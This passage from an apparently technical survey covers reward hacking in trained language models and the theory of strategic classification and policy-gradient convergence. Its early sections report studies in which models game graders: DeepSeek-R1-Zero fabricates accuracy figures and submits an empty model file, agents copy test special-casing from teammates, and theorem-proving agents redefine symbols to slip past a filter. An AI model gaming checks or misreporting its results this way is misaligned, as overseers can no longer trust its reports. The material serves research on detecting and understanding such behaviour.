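The result depends on how well each kind of learning transfers. If the habits transferred between environments as well as reward-seeking does, both would speed up by a factor of $M$, and the number of environments would not affect their relative speed. The original simulations included up to 10,000 environments that varied in similarity, with less transfer between dissimilar ones. Reward-seeking still benefited from diversity if it had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

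Whether real training meets those conditions is unknown. Reasoning about a grader takes tokens, so a length penalty would reduce the reward for doing it. Ordinary skills such as arithmetic also transfer widely and compete with reward-seeking wherever they earn the same reward. The toy model's creator warns against taking its details seriously and suggests first measuring skill and transfer in small language models. The o3 measurements don't test the prediction about varied training, because they compare earlier and later checkpoints of a single run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

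### Whether trained models hack on new tasks

If reinforcement learning taught only the exploits that work on the training tasks, a model trained with it should hack no more on unfamiliar tasks than related models without that training. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models access to a command line and files and assigned them multi-step jobs, such as building a data pipeline or investigating service logs. Every job could be done honestly, but also had shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or making up intermediate results.

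Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mostly on worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

R1-Zero seems to have found one of its exploits by searching within a single answer. Asked to train and evaluate a machine-learning model, it read the script that would check its submission and worked out that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. This exploit depended on the details of that script, so R1-Zero is unlikely to have learned it in training. In its written reasoning, R1-Zero described the decision as a way to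 produce a valid submission in limited time. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included some explicit rationale.

The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than the size of the gap suggests. Thaman calls it observational because the two models had entirely different training after pretraining. R1-Zero never had the training that made V3 a well-behaved assistant, so part of the gap may come from V3 having learned to avoid exploits. Testing the pretrained model they share would help, if it can use the tools. V3's rates for individual task families, 0.4% to 0.8%, are also hard to reconcile with the described sample. Ten instances of six steps make 60 observations per family, so even one exploit would be a rate of 1.7%. Still, a counting problem that small could hardly explain a difference of 13 percentage points.

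Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the same exploits available. V3's exploit rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had used no exploits on the standard tasks, used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of evaluations. Increases that small are not statistically significant for a single model, but no model's rate fell. The models' parameters were the same for both versions of the tasks. A developer who sees no exploits on easy tasks therefore can't assume that the exploit rate will start at zero when training moves on to harder ones.

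### Copying exploits from other agents

An exploit can also become common without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's exploit labeled as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

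The shared record could have had this effect by showing agents how to pass the test or by suggesting that doing so was allowed. Vaid ran several experiments to separate the two:

- A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no example of an exploit, led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Without the sentence, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 did.
- Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
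- When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 exploits. Of the 172 agents who then saw an exploit in the record, 59 still cheated.

The first experiment shows that many agents already knew how to write the exploit and needed only a reason to think it acceptable. But most agents still copied after the audit, so permission is probably not the whole explanation, and a working example seems to matter too.

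The effect shrank once the context changed. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted exploit cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, with no labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this cheating was probably not imitation, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. When the networks moved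 to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Not every model copies the exploits it sees. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted exploit. Hu and colleagues also found differences between models when they showed other models the work of their trained reward hackers. Claude Opus 4.7 used the `conftest.py` exploit in 51.5% of its submissions after seeing three passing programs from the hacking Qwen model, and in 84.9% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 and most of the open models stayed below 1%, but some of those open models may have been unable to implement the exploit.

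In a control experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced the source with models that had only read the documents or had only undergone reinforcement learning. Almost nothing spread from either, so the small model needed both before much stronger models would copy from it.

Whether an exploit keeps spreading after its source has gone depends on how often honest work succeeds. Suppose a small fraction $x$ of passing programs are exploits, and each new agent sees $k$ of them. The chance that it sees an exploit is about $kx$. Let $\theta$ be the probability that it copies one it has seen, and let $u$ be the rate at which agents pass honestly otherwise. The fraction of exploits among the next round's passing programs is then roughly

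$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\,x.$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the exploits' share is multiplied by 1.7 each round if honest attempts pass 30% of the time, but by only 0.56 if they pass 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues' experiments followed this pattern. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. On hard tasks, several models kept passing exploits along after the original hacker had left the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one exploit became more common along the chain, and the code came to include more persuasive justifications for it.

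Something similar has happened outside a controlled experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports on agents that were proving theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. While working around a minor fault in the grader, one agent noticed that a filter blocked only four commands, so it could still redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looked for good technique, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

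Incidents like this don't show how much the agents influenced one another. In another case, agents exchanged exploits on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw an exploit.

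In all these cases the agents' parameters stayed fixed, so the copying stopped when the shared context ended. If agents could see one another's work during reinforcement learning, an exploit that one found by luck could appear in many rollouts within a few training steps, and the updates could then make it permanent. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted exploit has lasting effects once it enters a training set or a shared memory.

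## When local search ends at the best response

An agent that improves its payoff in small steps sometimes ends up at the same point a best responder would choose directly. Optimization theory guarantees this if the payoff has no peak lower than the highest one, its slope stays large enough to follow, the agent takes enough steps, and the rule does not change.

The simplest way to rule out lower peaks is with a concave payoff, meaning one whose slope never increases as the agent moves in a straight line. Suppose each unit of change $x$ adds 0.1 to an applicant's score and the cost is $x^2/16$. The payoff's slope is $0.1 - x/8$, which is zero only at $x = 0.8$, so an applicant who keeps moving uphill ends there from any starting point. Few classifiers produce a concave payoff, because their scores tend to be almost flat far below the cut-off, rise steeply near it and flatten out again above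 it.

A weaker condition is enough, as Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) explain in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. Let $u(x)$ be the payoff and $u^*$ its highest value. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition requires some number $\mu > 0$ such that, for every $x$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla u(x)\|^2 \;\geq\; \mu\,\big(u^* - u(x)\big).$$

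Wherever the payoff is below its maximum, there must be a slope, and a larger shortfall requires a steeper one. A lower peak would violate this condition because the slope there is zero while the payoff is still below the maximum.

Under this condition, gradient ascent approaches the maximum payoff. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and each step is $1/L$ times the gradient. Each step then raises the payoff by at least $\|\nabla u\|^2/2L$, which under the condition is at least $\mu/L$ of the remaining shortfall. After $n$ steps, at most $(1-\mu/L)^n$ of the original shortfall remains. For example, the function $-x^2 - 3\sin^2 x$ isn't concave but satisfies the condition with $\mu = 1/32$. Here $L = 8$, so each step removes at least 1/256 of the remaining shortfall, and 1,200 steps remove at least 99% of the original.

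Karimi and colleagues show that with noisy gradients and a constant step size, the shortfall still shrinks exponentially at first, but an average error proportional to the step size can remain. The condition rules out stationary points that aren't optimal, and they point out that typical deep neural networks have such points. A developer therefore can't count on the condition holding when training a policy.

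All of this assumes a fixed payoff. If the bank moves its cut-off during the climb, the applicant may be heading for a point that is no longer the best response, and the outcome depends on how fast each side adjusts.

### An applicant facing a soft cut-off

Consider an agent that starts at 0 and can move to any $x$ at a cost of $x^2/16$. Its score is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, centered at 2, so its payoff is

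$$u(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-2)}} - \frac{x^2}{16}.$$

A larger $k$ makes the cut-off steeper. In the limit it becomes a hard threshold, with a score of 0 below 2 and 1 from 2 upward.

| Score | Gradient ascent stops at | Payoff there | Best response | Best payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $k = 2$ | 2.66 | 0.347 | 2.66 | 0.347 |
| $k = 4$ | 0.011 | 0.0003 | 2.58 | 0.494 |
| Hard threshold | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |

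With $k = 2$, the payoff rises steadily from 0 to the best response. With $k = 4$, the score's slope at the start is only 0.0013, and the cost's slope, $x/8$, cancels the score's slope at $x = 0.011$. Beyond that point the payoff falls to about $-0.05$ at $x = 1.20$, then climbs to 0.494. An agent that started just past 1.20, with its costs still measured from 0, would reach the best response. The dip appears once $k$ exceeds about 2.39. With the hard threshold, the payoff has no slope at 0, so the agent never moves.

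When the cut-off is sharper, a best responder gains more because it can stop closer to the cut-off, but an agent that follows the slope gains less. A best-response model would therefore be most wrong about the slope-following agent when gaming offers the largest gain.

Even with $k = 2$, progress is slow at first. Here $L$ is about 0.51, and each step is $1/L$ times the slope. After 10 steps the agent is at $x = 0.54$ and has a payoff of 0.033, less than a tenth of the best. It needs 16 steps to pass $x = 1$ but only 5 more to reach 2.66. Rare exploits had the same slow start in the takeover times.

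The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition holds along this path, but only with $\mu$ at about 0.001, because the slope drops to 0.025 near $x = 0.35$. The resulting bound guarantees that the agent will close 99% of the gap within about 2,400 steps, but the agent takes only 21. A developer can use a guarantee like this to predict where training will end, but it gives a poor estimate of how many steps training will take.

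Measuring the slope again after every step also matters. The agents in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* move only once, extrapolating from their starting point. The paper proves that agents who know the first $K$ derivatives best-respond if and only if the rule is a polynomial of degree $K$ or less, which a sigmoid is not. With $k = 2$, an agent that knows only the slope at 0 moves to 0.28, and one that also knows the curvature moves to 0.62. Gradient ascent reaches 2.66 using only the slope at each point. With $k = 4$, all three end up near 0.011.

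### Approximate best response

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define a way to say how far an agent falls short. For $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a response is an $\varepsilon$-best response if its payoff is at least $\varepsilon$ times the best achievable payoff:

$$f(x') - c(x, x') \;\geq\; \varepsilon \cdot \max_{z}\,\big[f(z) - c(x, z)\big].$$

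An $\varepsilon$ near 1 therefore means a nearly optimal response. Their main theorem needs only approximate best responses. It shows that anyone who can design classifiers that lead people to improve, and not just to game them, must have solved a causal inference problem.

In the sigmoid example, the $k = 2$ agent has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1 after ten steps and 1 at the end, while the $k = 4$ agent never gets above 0.0007. These ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every score would raise the $k = 4$ agent's $\varepsilon$ to 0.95 without changing either agent's behavior, so it makes more sense to compare gains over doing nothing.

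It is also hard to infer a policy's behavior from a high $\varepsilon$. If a faithful solution earns 0.9 and an exploit earns 1.0, a policy that always gives the faithful solution is a 0.9-best response that never hacks. That may be close enough for predicting the reward, but it doesn't help a developer predict whether the exploit will appear.

### Random actions and hard thresholds

A hard threshold need not stop an agent that randomizes. Suppose the agent chooses a target $\theta$, and its actual action is $\theta$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. A small increase in $\theta$ now makes the action slightly more likely to cross the threshold at 2. The slope of the expected payoff is

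$$\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{2-\theta}{s}\right) - \frac{\theta}{8},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve.

With $s = 1$ and a target of 0, about 2.3% of actions cross the threshold and the slope is 0.054. The slope stays positive until the target reaches about 2.63. The agent aims past 2 because the noise sometimes makes it fall short. Its average payoff at that target is 0.24, compared with 0.75 for a best responder that moves exactly to 2. Reducing the noise after finding the threshold would therefore raise the agent's payoff.

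With $s = 0.5$, only about one action in 32,000 crosses the threshold at the start. The slope there is 0.00027, and the cost stops the agent near 0.002. The expected payoff is smooth, but it has the same kind of dip as the steep sigmoid. Randomizing helps only if enough samples cross the threshold to outweigh the cost of moving toward it.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect in simulated physical tasks, such as throwing a ball past a wall. Flat regions regain a slope if some samples land outside them. The paper compares two ways of estimating that slope. The first differentiates the outcome of each sampled action. At a hard threshold this gives zero for every sample, so the estimate is wrong but looks perfectly precise. The second uses only the sampled rewards, as policy-gradient training of language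 models does, and is correct on average. A single batch can still miss the threshold. With $s = 1$ and a target of 0, 69% of batches of 16 contain no sample that crosses it.

Very steep but continuous cut-offs cause a similar problem for the method that differentiates outcomes. Suppose a sampled gradient is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. Its mean is 1, but 98% of batches of 16 contain only zeros. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) use a steepening sigmoid to demonstrate this problem in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* On standard robotics tasks, however, they found that the problem seemed to matter little, and that controlling the variance at each time step was enough for strong results.

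A language model always randomizes, at least during training. A pass/fail grader is a hard threshold for any single program, but the pass rate varies smoothly with the model's parameters. The slope can still be tiny. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero if the rewards of the model's answers to it have a small standard deviation. If an exploit earns 1.0 with probability 0.0001 and every other answer earns 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.002. The Adam optimizer doesn't solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, in which such a prompt still counts for almost nothing. (GRPO rescales each prompt separately, but only when its group contains different rewards.)

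Regularly sampling successes isn't always enough for a model to improve, either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that on some hard problems in GRPO runs, the model kept producing rewarded answers throughout training, but its success rate never improved. An exploit that appears regularly in rollouts might likewise fail to become more common.

### Computing responses to non-linear classifiers

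Researchers in strategic classification also use gradient ascent to estimate how people would respond to a classifier. A formula gives the best response to a linear classifier with a simple cost, but there is usually no formula for a neural network. Geary, Gao and Gouk tested gradient ascent as a substitute in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* and its 2026 follow-up, *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*.

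Since a yes-or-no decision has no slope, the gradient method replaces it with the underlying score $h$, whose sign determines the decision, and climbs $h(z) - c(x,z)$ over possible new features $z$. For a linear score with weights $\theta$ and a cost of $\|x-z\|^2/2$, the climb ends at $z = x + \theta$, so everyone moves the same distance. Say this distance is 1 and approval is worth 2. An applicant who is 0.2 short of the boundary moves 0.8 farther than necessary. One who is 1.5 short moves by 1 and still gets rejected, although reaching the boundary would have cost only 1.125.

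The payoff in this linear case is concave, so local search finds its highest point. The mistake arises because the search maximizes the wrong payoff. Geary and colleagues' experiments therefore test both local search and the substitution of this payoff for the correct one, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning follows an estimate of the slope of its actual expected reward.

Their alternative looks for the cheapest change that wins approval. It adds a penalty for falling short of the boundary and keeps raising the penalty while the applicant remains rejected, which drives the search across. This too is a local method, and it finds the best response for certain only if every local optimum is global. (The papers give a convex $h$ and a convex cost as an example, but that isn't enough. If $h(z) = z^2 - 1$, an applicant at 0.1 has a locally cheapest route to approval on each side, at $-1$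 and at 1, and only the move to 1 is the best response.)

After running either method, the researchers discard any move that fails to win approval or costs 2 or more. Everyone who still games the classifier would also have done so under best response, so the method that finds more of these people is closer to the true best response.

With linear classifiers, the penalty method found more people who could game the classifier than the gradient method did on all nine datasets in the 2026 paper. With neural networks, it found more on eight. On Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset, the gradient method found that 5% of people could game the network, and the penalty method found 21%. On another dataset, the figures were 0% and 29%. On the one exception, the gradient method found slightly more, 17.3% against 15.6%.

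The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the setup. The 2025 paper used the same loan data, but with plain distance as the cost instead of squared distance. On an ordinary neural network, the two methods nearly tied, at 60.8% and 61.2%. On a network constrained to be convex, the figures were 26.6% and 79.8%.

Planning for the wrong response can leave a designer worse off than ignoring gaming. On data about bank customers, the 2026 paper measured accuracy after people had responded, using both methods together as the closest available approximation of a best response. An ordinary network was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a network trained to withstand the gradient method's responses and 81.3% for one trained to withstand the penalty method's.

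### How fast softmax policies converge

A softmax policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers has no inferior peaks to get stuck on, but its slope can become extremely small. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) work out the consequences in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Let $r^*$ be the highest reward, $p^*$ the probability of the answer that earns it, and $J$ the average reward. They prove that

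$$\|\nabla J\| \;\geq\; p^*\,(r^* - J).$$

This resembles the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, except that the guaranteed slope shrinks along with $p^*$. In one of their examples, three answers earn 5, 4 and 4, and the policy gives the best one probability $2\delta$. When $\delta$ is tiny, the policy's average score is almost 1 below the best possible, but the slope is at most $3\delta$.

With exact gradients and a suitable step size, the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the best answer's lowest probability during training. If all $K$ answers start equally likely, the shortfall is at most $5K^2/t$. For 1,000 answers, it takes 500 million steps to bring this bound to 0.01. Real convergence can be much faster, but Mei and colleagues also prove that the shortfall eventually shrinks no faster than $1/t$.

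They show how the initialization matters with an example of three answers that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the 5% and the 1%, the policy first moved toward the answer worth 0.9, and the probability of the best answer fell. The policy took more than 7,000 steps to escape. For most of that time it was roughly a 0.9-best response and gave the wrong answer almost every time.

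A bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization, speeds up convergence to an exponential rate by keeping every answer's probability from falling too low. But the policy then converges to an approximation of the best response, in which each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the bonus. With $\tau = 0.1$, the answers worth 1.0 and 0.9 end up with probabilities of about 73% and 27%.

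Tasks with many successive decisions can be far slower. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct a task with at most three actions in each state. The policy starts by choosing uniformly at random, and training uses exact gradients. Even so, bringing the average shortfall down to 0.07, with individual rewards between $-1$ and 1, takes at least

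$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead matter.

The states that matter form a chain. The number of steps needed to learn each one is at least roughly the number needed for the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If the first state took 1,000 steps, the third would take at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness to the probability of the best action getting close to zero. This can happen when the best action looks bad until the policy has learned what to do afterwards,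 because training makes the action less likely in the meantime.

Li and colleagues built this task to be hard, so the problem it shows may not be typical. The natural gradient, which PPO and some other popular algorithms build on, avoids this problem. The number of steps it needs doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only polynomially with the horizon.

These results assume exact gradients, so they leave out the difficulty of sampling good behavior. On long tasks that give a reward only at the end, the number of possible rollouts grows exponentially with the task's length. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) calls this obstacle a search barrier.

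### Plateaus followed by sudden change

A policy can also keep to one strategy for a long time and then switch abruptly to a better one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained a neural network to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, with a larger reward for getting there sooner. In the setting they examined most closely, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the others.

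At first the network learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. The reward stayed nearly constant during each stage and rose quickly between them. Only the last strategy is a best response, but a developer watching the reward could easily have mistaken either earlier plateau for the end of training.

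The stages depended on the task. When the cheese was in a random place at least 60% of the time and a longer route reduced the reward only slightly, the network went directly from the first strategy to the last.

To explain the plateaus, Elliott and colleagues analyze an idealized Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ rollouts. It favors strategies with a low value of

$$n\,G + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $G$ is the strategy's regret, meaning how far its reward falls short of the optimum, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. (More exactly, $\lambda$ depends on how much of the nearby parameter space performs almost equally well. Simple strategies have more.) With little data, the complexity term can outweigh a difference in regret. If a better strategy has a $\lambda$ that is higher by $\delta\lambda$ and a regret that is lower by $\delta G$, the learner switches to it when

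$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

Suppose the difference in complexity is 100. The switch then comes after about 9,100 rollouts if the better strategy improves the reward by 0.1, and after about 117,000 rollouts if it improves the reward by 0.01.

In the grid experiments, the estimated complexity rose with each new strategy, averaging 28, then 126, then 329. This fits the theory, but nobody has yet shown how the Bayesian learner relates to training by gradient steps, so we can't use the formula to predict when a real run will switch strategies. The experiments also used a single small gridworld, so the results may not carry over to language models.

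If the same trade-off applies to language models, a complicated exploit could be absent for most of a run and then take over quickly. A simple exploit could come first. Special-casing the visible tests is often simpler than solving the problem, and it earns part of the reward under a grader that gives partial credit. A policy might then keep special-casing the tests until it had trained on enough rollouts for the more complicated, honest solution to replace it.

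## No-regret learning agents facing a classifier

If the bank can revise its rule every round, the convergence guarantees above no longer apply. Theorists instead judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by taking the single best action in every round.

Let $r_{i,t}$ be what action $i$ would earn in round $t$, and $J_t$ the agent's average payoff in that round, given the probabilities with which it chose its action. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

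$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t.$$

A no-regret learner guarantees that $R_T/T$ goes to zero whatever the sequence of payoffs.

An agent that best-responds in every round never has positive regret, but it is possible to have no regret and still be far from best-responding. Suppose a lender accepts only bank statements in odd rounds and only tax returns in even rounds, and acceptance is worth 1. A best responder earns 1 every round. An applicant who picks a document by coin flip each round earns 0.5 on average. Always sending the same document would also earn 0.5 on average, so this applicant has no regret on average.

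A regret bound also limits only the total regret over all rounds. An agent with a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, may have received no reward for the first 100 rounds, when an exploit would have given it a reward of 1 per round.

### Multiplicative weights

The standard no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. The learner gives each action a starting weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round $t$, it observes the reward $r_{i,t}$ that each action $i$ would have earned and multiplies that action's weight by $e^{\eta r_{i,t}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

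Suppose the faithful solution is worth 0.8 and the exploit 1.0, with starting weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and a step size of 1. After one round the weights are 2.203 and 0.027, so the exploit's probability has risen from 1% to 1.22%. Each round multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, and its probability passes one half after 23 rounds. The natural gradient also took 23 units of time from the same start.

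The times agree because multiplicative weights is the natural gradient in discrete steps. Suppose a training step raises a softmax policy's logits by small amounts $\delta_i$. The average reward then rises by about $\mathrm{Cov}(\delta, r)$, and the policy moves by a KL divergence of about $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/2$, both computed with the current probabilities. For a given variance, the covariance is largest when $\delta_i$ is proportional to $r_i$, apart from a constant added to every logit, which doesn't change the policy. The natural gradient therefore adds $\eta r_i$ to each logit, which multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta r_i}$.

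One can also write multiplicative weights as a best response to the past. If $S_i$ is the total that action $i$ would have earned so far and $\pi_1$ is the initial policy, the learner's current probabilities maximize

$$\sum_i p_i S_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_1).$$

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the version that starts from equal probabilities, where the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness. The general version penalizes the learner for moving away from its initialization, much as an applicant faces a penalty for moving away from its true features. But the learner responds to the sum of all past rules, while the applicant responds to the current one.

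### How the initialization enters the bound

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and some action $i$ starts with probability $q$. To bound the regret against that action, track the logarithm of the total weight, starting from zero. After $T$ rounds the total weight is at least the weight of action $i$ alone, so its logarithm is at least $\eta S_i - \ln(1/q)$. In each round the logarithm grows by at most $\eta J_t + \eta^2/8$, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. Combining the two gives

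$$S_i - \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t \;\leq\; \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The step size that minimizes the right-hand side is $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln(1/q)/T}$, and the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,\ln(1/q)}{2}}.$$

For 10,000 rounds and an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million, the bound is about 263, or 0.026 per round. If the exploit starts at 1%, the bound is about 152, so making the exploit 10,000 times rarer raises the bound by only 73%. A rough estimate of $q$ is enough to tune the step size. Tuning it for a 1% exploit raises the bound for the one-in-a-million exploit from 263 to 303.

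The plain gradient does much worse than multiplicative weights. With the same payoffs of 0.8 and 1.0, starting probability of one in a million and tuned step size of about 0.105, multiplicative weights raises the exploit's probability to one half after about 660 rounds, with a total regret of about 131. The plain gradient takes about 24 million rounds to make the same change. After 10,000 rounds its policy has hardly moved, and its regret is about 2,000, the full 0.2 per round.

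### When the learner sees only sampled rewards

Multiplicative weights updates the exploit's weight in every round, even when the learner did something else, so it requires the reward the exploit would have earned. An applicant who can read last year's admission rule can work this out, but a policy in training usually can't because it receives rewards only for its own rollouts.

If the policy samples one rollout per round and each rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the exploit, the exploit has a 99% chance of never appearing in 10,000 rounds. No update rule can then respond to its reward, and the regret is again about 2,000.

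Some algorithms do guarantee no regret from sampled rewards. The best known, EXP3, divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it, so rare actions count for more when they appear. In its classic form, it also chooses uniformly among all $K$ actions in a small share of rounds. This forced exploration eventually finds every exploit, but the regret bound now grows like $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 2,100, ignoring constants. When the actions are whole programs, $K$ is so large that the bound guarantees nothing for any feasible run.

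Ordinary policy-gradient training has no forced exploration, so we can't assume that a trained policy is a no-regret learner. Theorems about no-regret learners are more useful for predicting how a policy shifts between behaviors it already samples often than for predicting whether it will find a rare one.

### Agents who remember past classifiers

In strategic classification, the designer wants to know how many mistakes a learning agent will cause. Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm makes a limited number of mistakes, however long it runs, provided that agents see the current rule and best-respond to it, and that some rule in a known set makes no mistakes. Shao and colleagues study the case where the designer hides the current rule and agents know only the earlier ones, as when a university publishes past cut-offs.

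Their agents respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, in which a classifier from $k$ rounds before the latest one has $\gamma^{k}$ times the latest one's weight. When $\gamma$ is near 0, agents assume that this round's classifier will be the same as last round's, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, they give all past classifiers about equal weight.

A long memory is harmful when the designer corrects an error. Suppose the bank has long approved people who present document L, then discovers that it should approve document R instead, and that deserving applicants can present either. After $n$ rounds of the new rule, L still has a weight of $\gamma^n$ in the applicants' average and R has $1-\gamma^n$. Deserving applicants would switch at once if they saw the new rule, but instead they keep presenting L, and the bank keeps rejecting them, until $\gamma^n$ falls below one half. This takes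 7 rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

Shao and colleagues prove that this sort of delay can multiply the designer's mistakes by a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. In other cases, small errors in the applicants' estimate act like arbitrary tie-breaks, so the extra factor is the manipulation graph's in-degree (how many feature vectors can pass for the same one). The best algorithm they found for large sets of rules incurs both factors at once, up to logarithmic factors. Whether a designer must ever incur both is still open.

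That algorithm is designed to change the rule only after the current one has made a set number of mistakes (12 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 111 for $\gamma = 0.99$). By then older rules have at most a third of the weight in the agents' average, so the agents respond to the current rule except in ties. If the set of candidate rules is small, the designer can instead approve anything that at least one remaining candidate would approve, and discard the candidates responsible for each wrong approval. This method makes at most two mistakes per candidate, regardless of how long the agents' memory is.

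### Why regret is hard to apply to applicants

These agents follow a fixed formula. Researchers who study auctions and contracts make a more general assumption, which is only that agents have low regret, but Shao and colleagues give two reasons why this is difficult in strategic classification.

One difficulty is that agents have different options. An applicant with 640 points may be able to reach 685, while one with 500 can't. "Always present 685" is therefore not available in every round, so the ordinary definition of regret has no fixed action to use as a benchmark. A variant called sleeping regret counts an action only in the rounds where it is available, but nobody has yet obtained useful guarantees for it in this setting.

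The other problem is that regret bounds usually grow with the number of actions, and every possible feature vector is an action. A good initialization would help with this. In the bound above, $\ln(1/q)$ stays small if the learner starts with a reasonable probability $q$ on the right action, even if there are millions of others. If the learner starts from a uniform distribution over $K$ actions, the term is $\ln K$.

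A language model has the first problem too, because a program that answers one prompt is useless for another. One fix is to treat kinds of behavior, such as special-casing the visible tests, as the actions. But then the payoff of an action depends on how well the policy carries it out, which changes during training.

### Two classifiers and unlimited mistakes

Even standard learning algorithms can cause the designer trouble in a tiny problem. In Shao and colleagues' example, an applicant at a base position B can stay there, move to L or move to R. Of the two candidate rules, one approves only L and the other only R.

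For the first half of the rounds, every applicant starts at B and deserves approval, which is consistent with both candidate rules. An adversary then picks as correct the rule whose position the designer has approved less often, or either rule if they are tied.

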